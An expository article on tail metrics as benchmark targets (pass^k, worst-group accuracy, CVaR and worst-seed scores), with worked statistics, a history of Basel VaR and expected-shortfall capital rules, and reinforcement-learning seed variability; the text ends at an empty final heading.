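# Reliability and tail metrics as benchmark targets: pass^k, worst-group accuracy, CVaR and worst-seed scores

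## What an average hides, and four ways to score the worst cases

A machine learning benchmark is a set of tasks that developers all run their systems on, and a public leaderboard ranks the systems by score. The score is usually an average, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. A smaller family of scores, called tail metrics here, depends mainly on the worst results, such as failed attempts, results for the group of users the system serves worst, and the most serious mistakes. Some tail metrics have become benchmark targets, which means developers compete on them publicly and choose or train systems to raise them.

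*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem that fixes what a system must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a leaderboard. In MNIST, an early and famous benchmark, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy on the evaluation images. The US defence research agency DARPA made this format the norm in the late 1980s, after researchers it funded had repeatedly promised machine translation or object recognition within a few years and had not come close. Competitors got the training data, but their systems were tested on data that neither the competitors nor the systems had seen.

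The organisers compute the score by grading each evaluation item and taking the mean, so every item counts equally. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that mean is a good estimate of how a system would do on fresh items if the evaluation data are independent of the systems under test, the items are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. The mean suits someone who cares about the total, such as a company that sorts a million photographs and can tolerate some errors, but it is much less suitable for the person affected by an error. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable where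 nobody does.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A has a 0.6 probability of success each time it attempts a task. Agent B always solves 60 of the tasks and never solves the other 40. In a single trial (one attempt at each task), both solve 60 tasks on average, so their average success rate on one trial, written pass^1, is 0.60. A leaderboard that reports only pass^1 cannot distinguish them. Rabanser and colleagues make the same general point that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

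If each agent runs every task eight times, A's chance of solving any one task every time is 0.6^8, or about 0.017, so on average it solves fewer than two of the hundred tasks in all eight trials. B still solves its 60. Pass^8 is the probability that all eight trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks, so it is about 0.017 for A and 0.60 for B.

A and B are the two extremes. An agent with a pass^1 of 0.60 can have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.017 to 0.60, depending on how unevenly its successes are spread across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore warn against computing pass^k from the overall mean instead of estimating it for each task and then averaging. Real agents tend to mix the two patterns. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, which uses simulated customer-service conversations,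 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one trial and about 25% on all eight. With the same one-trial average, an agent like A would have solved 2% on all eight, and one like B 61%. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time.

Pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight trials succeeds, reverses the order of A and B. A scores above 0.999 and B stays at 0.60. Both rankings are valid. If a program can easily check each answer and keep a good one, as when code has to pass automatic tests, A is far more useful, but a customer who wants a refund does not get eight attempts. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates this with a die. Ten rolls produce at least one six 83% of the time, although the chance on each roll is only one in six. People who use agents often need several steps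 in a row to work, and the chance that all of them work falls exponentially with the number of steps.

B also has a practical advantage, because its operator can find out which 40 tasks fail and send them to a human. A's operator can't do this, since any task may fail. But a customer who brings one of B's 40 tasks will never get it done, however often they try, and a pass^8 of 0.60 doesn't show who those customers are. If they all wrote in the same language, we would need a different metric to find that out.

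### Four tail metrics

Pass^k deals with variation between repeated trials of the same task. It is the probability that all k trials succeed, averaged over tasks, and evaluators estimate it from the number of successes on each task. Outcomes vary even when the agent, task and tools stay the same, because language models generate text partly at random. In τ-bench, a second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer and adds more variation.

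To compute worst-group accuracy, the evaluator divides the test data in advance into groups by kind of person or input, measures accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. Suppose a spam filter is right on 95% of 900 English messages and 50% of 100 Turkish ones. Its average accuracy is 90.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) explains that accuracy on a large group affects the average more than accuracy on a small one, so a system can score well on average and badly for a minority.

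Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance and applies to outcomes that differ in size. To calculate it, one picks a share of cases, such as the worst 5%, and averages their outcomes. Over 1,000 trading days, this would be the average loss on the 50 worst days. Value at risk (VaR), a related measure, is the loss that only 5% of days exceed, and it stays the same however bad those days are. For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

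A worst-seed score is the lowest result from training a system several times with different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or an evaluation. The same training method can produce a good system with one seed and a useless one with another.

### Two questions for any such score

Any of these metrics can describe a system. To also serve as a benchmark target, a metric needs to produce repeatable scores and rankings, and its scores need to mean the same thing after people have optimised for them.

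Average scores are often stable across repeated runs even when individual results are not. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 80% of single test runs gave the same verdict under all three evaluation seeds. Yet the models' scores under one seed correlated at 0.98 or higher with their scores under another, because most of the flips cancelled out in the mean. They would not cancel in the same way under pass^3, where one failure in three trials fails the task, so pass^3 and the average differ on exactly the cases that flipped. Many developers do not collect the data needed to measure this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for often reporting pass@1 (the same as pass^1) from a single run and rarely giving the number of runs.

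The worry about optimisation goes back to Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to benchmarks and lists ways a score can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure, including selective reporting and training on public data that contains the test items. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to teaching to the test, and Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes researchers who over time build models that exploit quirks of the data.

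It is unclear whether tail metrics are more or less exposed to this than averages. To raise a worst-group score, a developer has to improve whichever group scores lowest, and further gains on easy cases don't help. But turning agent A into agent B would raise pass^8 from 0.017 to 0.60 without changing the average. Some buyers would consider that an improvement, even though B never solves 40 tasks that A sometimes solved. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying causes of failure.

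### Why a measured minimum is noisy and too low

The standard error measures how far a score is likely to move on repetition. It is the typical distance between the measured score and the value it would have with unlimited data. When each item is right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the measured score and n is the number of items. A score of 0.80 on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.16/100) = 0.04. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, here from 0.72 to 0.88, should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items.

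More trials on the same tasks are only a partial substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and got an average of 0.48. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. Extra trials reduce execution noise, the uncertainty from running each task only a few times, but not task-sampling noise, the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks.

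The usual standard error formula is also unreliable for small samples. If an agent succeeds on all eight of its trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the agent can never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this method with fewer than a few hundred data points. Tail metrics are more likely than averages to fall below that threshold, since the worst group in a dataset may also be one of the smallest.

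Taking the minimum of noisy scores biases the result downward. Suppose a test set has ten groups of 100 examples each, and the system's true accuracy is 0.80 in every group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04 and is about equally likely to fall above or below 0.80. The lowest score exceeds 0.80 only if all ten do, which has about a one in a thousand chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true accuracy. The expected worst-group score is therefore 0.80 − 1.54 × 0.04, or about 0.74, so the system appears six points worse on one group even though it is equally accurate on all ten.

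The minimum is also noisier than the average. In the same example, its standard deviation across test sets is about 0.023, compared with 0.013 for the average over all 1,000 examples. Which group scores worst is pure chance here, so a different group would score worst on a new test set nine times out of ten.

The bias grows with the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 subjects with 20 visual styles to build image datasets with 400 groups each. It approximates the expected minimum of n equal groups as the mean minus √(2 ln n) standard errors. This formula is meant for large n and overstates the drop for ten groups (2.15 standard errors, where the exact figure is 1.54), but the drop does grow with n. With 400 groups of 100 examples, all truly at 0.80, the lowest measured accuracy would be near 0.68. The paper adds that having more groups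 also makes it more likely that one of them really is hard, so a low score can come from chance or from a hard group. The bias is largest for systems whose accuracy is most equal across groups. It almost disappears when one group is far worse than all the others, because that group nearly always has the lowest measured score.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the corresponding error in measures of the gap between groups, such as the highest accuracy minus the lowest. They simulated 5,000 people split into equal groups, with the number of groups ranging from five to 150. Every measure they tried overstated the true differences, even when all groups had the same true accuracy, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Bootstrapping, a common remedy that resamples the data to obtain error bars, did not fix this because it adds a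 second layer of noise. They could correct one measure, the variance between groups, by subtracting the part due to sampling noise, but they had no comparably simple correction for measures based on extremes.

Worst-seed scores depend on how many seeds a team trains. If results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of five runs is on average about 12 points below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is about 19 points below. A team that trains more seeds will therefore tend to report a worse score for the same method. Pass^k avoids this bias because Yao and colleagues' estimator is correct on average, though it can still be noisy. Selection effects are a separate problem that raises reported scores when developers publish the best of several noisy results.

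Averaging over several bad cases instead of taking the single worst reduces the problem. Mussard and colleagues propose the mean accuracy of the M lowest groups, which resembles CVaR with groups in place of losses. In the example with ten equal groups, the mean of the three lowest would be about 0.757, which is closer to the true 0.80 than the lowest group's 0.74.

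## Tail-risk measures as banking rules, 1996 to 2019

Since the late 1990s, international rules have tied the capital a bank must hold against trading losses to a tail metric, an estimate of how large those losses could become. Capital is shareholder funding that can absorb a loss before the bank fails to pay its debts. It is expensive, so banks have a financial reason to lower the estimate, much as AI developers have a reason to raise a benchmark score. The rules first used VaR, which regulators later replaced with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall.

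### Computing VaR and CVaR

Let L be the loss over some period, with profits as negative losses, and let p be the fraction of cases counted as the worst. VaR is the smallest number v for which the probability that L exceeds v is at most p. Banks usually quote 1 − p, so a 99% VaR has p = 0.01. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction p of cases.

Suppose a bank records these losses on ten trading days, in millions of dollars: −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. With p = 0.2, the VaR is 2, because losses exceed 2 on two days out of ten. The CVaR is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. If the worst loss had been 100 instead of 10, the CVaR would rise to 52 and the VaR would still be 2.

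Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to compute both numbers at once. Their method uses the formula

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + (1/p) × E[max(L − η, 0)] },

where E is the expected value. One can think of η as a reserve that the bank sets aside in advance, with every dollar of loss beyond the reserve costing 1/p dollars, or five dollars in the example. Adding a dollar to the reserve costs one dollar and saves 1/p dollars whenever the loss exceeds the reserve. This breaks even when the loss exceeds the reserve with probability p, which is the condition that defines VaR. The best reserve is therefore the VaR, and the total cost at that reserve is the CVaR. For the ten losses above, η = 0 gives 9, η = 6 gives 8, and any η between 2 and 4 gives the minimum of 7.

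The formula makes CVaR much easier to minimise than VaR. When losses depend linearly on the bank's positions, the expression in braces is convex in the reserve and the positions together, so an algorithm can search over both without getting stuck in a local minimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev also suggested uses outside finance, and reinforcement learning researchers later applied CVaR across training runs. In a follow-up paper, *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that an investor's choice between VaR, CVaR and variance matters only when losses are not normally distributed.

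Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, gives an example from Marco Avellaneda in which VaR ranks a diversified portfolio as riskier than a concentrated one. A $100 bond pays $2 with probability 99% and otherwise loses the full $100. An investor can buy 100 units of one such bond, or one unit each of 100 bonds that default independently. With the single bond, the chance of any loss is only 1%, so the 95% VaR is a profit of $200. With 100 bonds, at least three default about 8% of the time, and the 95% VaR is a loss of $106. CVaR at the same level ranks the diversified portfolio as safer, at about $150 compared with $1,840 for the single bond.

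### The 1996 capital rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, published its first capital rules for market risk in January 1996. Banks could follow a standard method or, under supervision, use their own internal models (*Press Release on Market Risk*, 1996). The rules were to take effect by the end of 1997.

Banks using internal models had to compute VaR every day at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, from at least one year of historical data, according to a document from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A bank's capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the preceding 60 business days. The 60-day average limited how far one odd estimate could move the charge. The factor of three left some margin for error, though Daníelsson considered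 its size arbitrary.

### What banks and investors do under a VaR limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, derived how a rational investor would respond to a VaR limit. Their investor maximises expected utility from wealth at a fixed future date. The limit caps the probability of ending below some floor, such as 90% of starting wealth, at a small number α, such as 1%.

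An investor following the best strategy under this limit behaves in good markets much like someone with no limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor has bought enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor has no protection, because it costs the most there and does not help meet the limit. Paying for protection in moderately bad markets leaves the investor with less wealth in the worst ones than if there had been no limit.

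The investor's wealth at the deadline is above the floor in good markets and exactly at the floor in many others. It is never just below the floor, so any outcome under it is a large loss. If the market nears the boundary of the uninsured region before the deadline, the investor may also hold more shares than an unconstrained investor would, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

Under the parameter values that Basak and Shapiro tried, a VaR limit made losses in the worst markets 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit. Those losses were often two to ten times larger than under an alternative rule that limits the expected size of losses below the floor. The comparison with no limit is the better measure of the harm from VaR, which is modest. The larger ratios mostly reflect how much protection the alternative would have given. That alternative resembles a CVaR limit, but it measures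 losses from a fixed floor and weights them by market prices. Alexander, Baptista and Yan (2007), in *Mean-variance portfolio selection with 'at-risk' constraints and discrete distributions*, compared VaR and CVaR limits directly. In their example, the two resulting portfolios had nearly the same VaR, but the one under the CVaR limit had a notably smaller CVaR.

Basak and Shapiro's investor does not intend to game the rule, but a bank that does can use options. Daníelsson describes a bank that buys one option and sells another, with strike prices chosen around its current VaR and the VaR it wants to report. The trades move the reported VaR to the desired level without breaking any rule, but they lower expected profit and increase the risk of large losses. This works because the regulator looks at only one point of the distribution, and Daníelsson argues that expected shortfall would make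 it impossible.

He also thought that regulation would undermine the models. Risk managers had treated markets like the weather, which forecasts do not change. But when many banks use similar models and limits, a rise in volatility pushes them over their limits together, and they all sell. Daníelsson stated this as a corollary to Goodhart's observation: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." His main example is the Russian crisis of 1998. The volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, many institutions breached their limits, and their sales drove prices down further.

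It's hard to say how much of this was due to the capital rules. Daníelsson notes that most banks would have cut their positions after such a shock anyway. He also describes a similar spiral in the 1987 stock market crash, before the rules existed. Many investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fall, and they all tried to sell at once. Shared strategies can therefore cause a spiral without any regulation, although a rule that makes banks behave more alike could make it worse.

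### The switch to expected shortfall

The 1996 rules had not prepared banks for the trading losses of the 2007–09 financial crisis. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR requirement, calibrated to a period of market stress. This raised capital requirements, but according to the Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), both versions of VaR ignored any loss with a probability below 1%. Banks therefore had an incentive to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but carried large tail risks. The Committee does not estimate how much of the crisis losses came from this incentive.

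In January 2016 the Basel Committee published new rules that replaced VaR with expected shortfall in the internal models approach. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. For normally distributed losses, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old 99% VaR of 2.33. A bank with rare but very large losses would get a higher figure than under VaR.

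The 2016 rules also addressed ways to lower capital requirements that did not involve the choice of metric. Under the old rules, a bank could move an asset between its trading book, which holds what it intends to trade, and its banking book, which falls under credit risk rules. It could pick whichever book required less capital. The 2016 rules specify where many instruments belong, and if a move reduces the requirement, the bank must hold the difference as extra capital. They also restrict expected shortfall to risks with enough observable market data and apply a separate charge to the rest.

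The Basel Committee revised the rules again in January 2019, in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, after its governing body had postponed their start from 1 January 2019 to 1 January 2022. The document has since become part of the consolidated Basel Framework, and expected shortfall remains the core measure for banks that use internal models. The Committee's standards bind banks only once each country writes them into its own rules.

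### Six observations in the tail

A year has about 250 trading days, so an expected shortfall computed directly from one year of daily losses is the average of the worst 2.5% of them, or about six losses. If the largest loss had been $60 million larger, the expected shortfall would be almost $10 million higher. The average over all 250 days would rise by only $0.24 million, and the 99% VaR would typically stay the same.

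How much noise this causes, and which measure is noisier, depends on how fat the tail is. Under a normal distribution, the standard large-sample formulas give a relative standard error of about 9% for the 97.5% expected shortfall and 10% for the 99% VaR, both from 250 days. Daily market returns have fatter tails. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, the errors grow to about 29% for expected shortfall and 23% for VaR.

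Real VaR forecasts were already unstable. Daníelsson tested several common models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 daily forecasts for each dataset. He divided the number of times losses exceeded the forecast by the expected number. A perfect model would score 1, and he considered 0.8 to 1.2 acceptable. At the 99% level, scores for one of the most widely used types of model ranged from 0.37 to 2.18. Forecasts sometimes doubled from one day to the next and then fell back. He tested only single assets, which left out the harder problem of how assets fall together. Years later, *Blame the models* (Daníelsson, 2008) still found that the most common models gave very inconsistent VaR forecasts.

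The ten-day horizon made the shortage of data worse. One year contains 25 separate ten-day periods, far too few to estimate a loss that should occur once in a hundred periods. Daníelsson put the minimum at 3,000 days of data. Most banks instead multiplied their one-day VaR by the square root of ten, as the Committee recommended. This scaling is correct if returns are normal, independent and equally volatile over time, but Daníelsson found that none of these conditions held. For a one-day VaR of $1 million, he thought a ten-day figure of $1.5 million was as plausible as one of $6 million.

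### Minimising a noisy tail

Optimisation makes estimation errors worse because it tends to select portfolios whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose a bank has 20 unrelated portfolios, each with normally distributed losses and a true expected shortfall of 2.34. It estimates each portfolio's expected shortfall from 250 days of data, with a standard error of about 0.20, and picks the portfolio with the lowest estimate. On average, the lowest of 20 such estimates is 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the chosen portfolio appears to have an expected shortfall of about 1.96 when the true figure is still 2.34.

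A bank that can choose its positions freely has many more than 20 options. Suppose it can buy or short any combination of several independent assets with no expected profit, whose returns are symmetric around zero and independent from day to day. With one asset and two days of data, there is a 50% chance that the price moved in the same direction on both days, in which case buying or shorting it would have made money on both. A classical result in geometric probability gives the same 50% chance for any number of assets, as long as there are twice as many days as assets. With 125 assets and 250 days, there is a 50% chance that some combination would have made a profit every day.

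That combination has a negative measured CVaR, meaning that even its worst days look profitable. Doubling the position doubles the apparent profit, so the minimisation has no finite answer, and the bank would seek the largest possible bet on a pattern that is pure chance. Limits on short selling or position sizes keep the bet finite, but they don't remove the noise that caused the problem.

Minimising VaR directly has a similar problem. *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk* notes that VaR is commonly optimised on a finite sample, and that the result may need an extremely large number of scenarios to generalise to new data. The paper proposes minimising CVaR instead and treating its level as a regularisation parameter to limit overfitting. The best level depends on how many scenarios are available.

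### Ranking forecasts of the tail

A regulator who lets banks build their own models also needs to know whose forecasts are better. The regulator can score forecasts of an average by squared error, and in the long run the forecaster who reports the true average does best. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a scoring rule exists. VaR is elicitable, and the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise provides a rule. A forecaster who reports η gets a penalty of η + max(L − η, 0)/p, and the expected penalty is lowest when η is the true VaR.

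Expected shortfall on its own has no such rule, as a small example shows. With p = 0.2, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst fifth of cases. In market A, the loss is always 5, so the expected shortfall is 5. In market B, the loss is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The worst fifth is then half losses of 10 and half losses of 0, so the expected shortfall is again 5. If a coin toss decides which market applies, the loss is 10 with probability 0.05 and 5 with probability 0.5, so the expected shortfall is 6.25. But any rule that makes 5 the best answer in both A and B must also make 5, not 6.25, the best answer for the coin toss, because the expected penalty there is the average of the expected penalties in A and B.

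There is a way around this, which is to ask for VaR and expected shortfall together. If the forecasts are v and e, with e positive, one suitable penalty is

ln(e) + [v + max(L − v, 0)/p] / e.

For any e, the expected value of the part in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, C. What remains is ln(e) + C/e, which is lowest at e = C, so forecasters do best by reporting both true values. Checking the accuracy of a single bank's expected shortfall forecasts is still harder than checking its VaR forecasts, for which a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. Expected shortfall checks must also consider the size of the losses on those few days, and Daníelsson cites work showing that they need much more data.

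### Which problems carry over to benchmarks

Several of these difficulties are specific to banking. A bank supplies the model that sets its own capital requirement, whereas a benchmark's organiser can choose the tasks, run the agents and count the failures. If the organiser can measure the failure rate directly, it doesn't need to rank forecasts of that rate, so elicitability matters much less. It can also run more trials, while banks can't collect more observations of a crisis like that of 2008. Many banks selling at once can make market conditions worse, but a benchmark task doesn't get harder because many developers prepared for it in the same way. Developers are more like banks when they run their own evaluations and decide how many runs to report.

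Tail data is generally scarce. A CVaR over the worst 5% of 100 tasks uses only five tasks, and a developer who tries many versions of an agent will tend to select one that got lucky on those five. More trials per task would reduce only execution noise.

Pass^8 can also create an incentive to neglect the worst cases, because a task adds very little to the score until the agent succeeds on it almost every time. Raising the success rate on a task from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.23 to its pass^8. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.60 adds less than 0.02, although this increases the average success rate ten times as much. A developer who competes on pass^8 therefore has a reason to improve the agent on tasks it nearly always solves and neglect the hardest ones, much as Basak and Shapiro's investor insures against moderately bad markets but not the worst ones.

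## Worst seeds and CVaR in reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2023

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions in an environment, often a simulation, and learns from the numerical rewards it receives. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy, and its total reward over one attempt at the task is the return. The random seed affects the network's starting weights and the random actions the system tries. The effects of an unlucky start can compound, because a policy that does badly early on also collects less useful experience to learn from.

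Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* how far differences between random seeds can mislead researchers. They trained TRPO, then a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, changing only the seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

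That p-value is misleading, because both groups came from the same algorithm and the true difference was zero. A sound test would give a value that low only about once in 600 tries. Perhaps the split was unusual, since there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The test also covered the whole of training, where neighbouring points on a curve are correlated, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Either problem could easily mislead a researcher comparing a new algorithm with an old one. Henderson and colleagues cite published papers that averaged fewer than five runs or selected the best few from a larger number.

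The size of the problem varied with the algorithm and the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TRPO had an average return of 2,965, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,854 to 3,076. DDPG averaged 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. Five runs were enough to estimate TRPO's average return on Hopper fairly precisely, but not DDPG's.

### Seven reliability metrics

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured and compared this variability separately from average performance. They measured dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which extreme values barely affect. They measured risk with CVaR, applied to the lowest scores instead of the largest losses. They looked at variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated attempts by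 a finished policy, which gave seven metrics in all.

Dispersion across time measures how much performance fluctuates during one training run. Steady improvement should not count against an algorithm, so Chan and colleagues compute the interquartile range of the changes between consecutive evaluations within a sliding window.

Short-term risk across time is the CVaR of the same changes, or the average size of the worst sudden drops. Long-term risk across time is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen from its highest point so far. Suppose an agent scores 10, 20, 30, 25, 20, 15 and 40 in successive evaluations. It never loses more than 5 points between evaluations, but by the sixth it is 15 points below its peak. Drawdown measures this slow forgetting, which the short-term metric would largely miss.

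Dispersion across runs is the interquartile range of different training runs' scores at the same point in training, after smoothing each curve. Risk across runs is the CVaR of the runs' final scores, so it estimates how good the worst runs are. Of the seven metrics, it is the closest to a worst-seed score.

The last two metrics, dispersion and risk across rollouts, apply after training. The evaluator freezes the policy and runs it on the task many times, and each attempt is a rollout. Rollouts resemble the repeated trials in pass^k, except that each one receives a graded return instead of a pass or fail.

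Variability tends to grow with scores, so Chan and colleagues divide each metric by a measure of the algorithm's performance, usually its range during training. They then rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks. This lets them combine tasks with very different reward scales, but an average rank does not show how much more reliable one algorithm is than another.

The first experiment compared five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs for each algorithm and task and 30 rollouts of every final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, at about the same level, and SAC was better than TD3 on every reliability metric during training. After training, however, both ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk across rollouts. The second experiment used existing data from four algorithms on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had significantly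 better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many reliability metrics, in some cases by a statistically significant margin.

The Atari data had only five runs per game. The worst 20% of five runs is a single run, so CVaR at the 20% level is the minimum, and a smaller percentage gives the same value. Averaging ranks over 60 games reduces the noise in the overall comparison, but the result for any one game is unreliable. The robot experiment, where the worst 20% is six runs, is better evidence about the tail. Chan and colleagues had tuned the algorithms in that experiment for final performance, so its rankings compare the reliability of algorithms that had not been tuned for reliability.

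### The worst of how many seeds?

The lowest score tends to fall as a researcher trains more seeds, so "the worst seed" is well defined only for a fixed number of seeds. The table shows how many standard deviations below the true mean two statistics fall on average, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Seeds trained | Lowest run | Mean of the worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
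| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.40 |

As the number of seeds grows, the estimate of CVaR at 20% approaches a fixed true value, 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, while the minimum has no fixed value to approach. With few seeds, the CVaR estimate makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it is.

*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) found that the worst run fell further below the mean when more seeds were tried, roughly as a normal distribution predicts. The paper tested image classifiers, not reinforcement learning systems, but image classifiers train quickly enough to try thousands of seeds. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the worst run was 1.8 to 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, depending on the model, against a predicted 2.2. With 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images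 in ten classes, it was 2.8 below, against a predicted 3.0. With 10,000 shorter runs on CIFAR-10, it was 4.4 below, against a predicted 3.9.

The best of those 10,000 runs had an accuracy of 90.83% and the worst 89.01%. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely consider a difference this large significant, and that some papers have been published because of such a difference. He suspects that many published results are overstated because researchers unintentionally search for lucky seeds each time they adjust and retrain a model. He recommends reporting the minimum and maximum along with the average and standard deviation. To interpret the minimum, readers also need to know how many seeds the researcher tried.

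Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, discuss the opposite practice, reporting the best of N runs. They point out that such a score describes a different algorithm, "train N times and keep the best", and that N runs provide only one observation of it. Similarly, the worst of five runs is one observation of a noisy quantity. If one algorithm is better than another by one standard deviation and a researcher trains each five times, comparing averages would rank them in the wrong order about 6% of the time, and comparing minimums about 14%.

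The organiser of a competition on worst-seed scores would have to fix the number of runs, because teams could otherwise gain an advantage by training fewer. The organiser would also have to make sure that no team secretly replaced a bad run.

DAWNBench was a competition to train a model to a given accuracy as fast as possible. According to Picard, it required CIFAR-10 entrants to submit 50 runs, at least half of which had to exceed 94% accuracy. In one good entry, 41 runs passed and the lowest reached 93.7%. The nine failures did not matter because the rule applied only to the median run. If all 50 runs had needed to pass, the team would have had to raise its worst run by 0.3 points, probably by training for longer.

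### Interquartile means and what they leave out

Agarwal and colleagues studied a different kind of reliability. They asked whether a published comparison between algorithms would give the same result if someone repeated the experiment. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

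Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most researchers could afford. Some papers had also compared algorithms scored by different rules. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was its best result from ten evaluations during training, and it was higher than the published score for an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it came out far ahead of CURL.

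"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommended three tools, which were released in a software library called rliable. The main summary score is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, it averages about 65 of the 130 scores. Extreme results therefore have little influence, which matters on Atari, where two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. The interquartile mean also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

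The second tool is a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. The researcher draws a random sample from the runs on each game, with replacement, and recomputes the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval. In the paper's tests, the method worked well from about ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The third tool is a performance profile, a graph of the share of runs that scored above each threshold.

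The interquartile mean excludes the lowest and highest quarters of scores by design, so it can miss failures in the tail. Suppose one algorithm scores 1.0 in every run, while another scores 1.0 in 80% of runs and zero in the rest. Both have an interquartile mean of 1.0, because the second algorithm's failures all fall in the excluded lowest quarter. The ordinary mean would show the difference, since the second algorithm averages 0.8. A performance profile would also show it, since only 80% of that algorithm's runs score above any threshold between zero and one.

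In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues suggest an optional score called "Difficulty Progress", the mean of the lowest 25% of runs. This is CVaR at the 25% level, but they pool the scores from all games first. If some games are much harder than others, most of the lowest quarter will come from those games, even if every seed performs equally well. The score then mainly reflects performance on hard games, as its name suggests. Finding bad seeds requires taking the worst runs within each game, as Chan and colleagues do.

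Researchers still use these tools. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means and bootstrap intervals alongside ordinary averages because they are less sensitive to outlier seeds. This is sensible for comparing two methods' typical performance, but someone who can train a system only once might get one of those outliers.

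### Is a bad seed a worse model?

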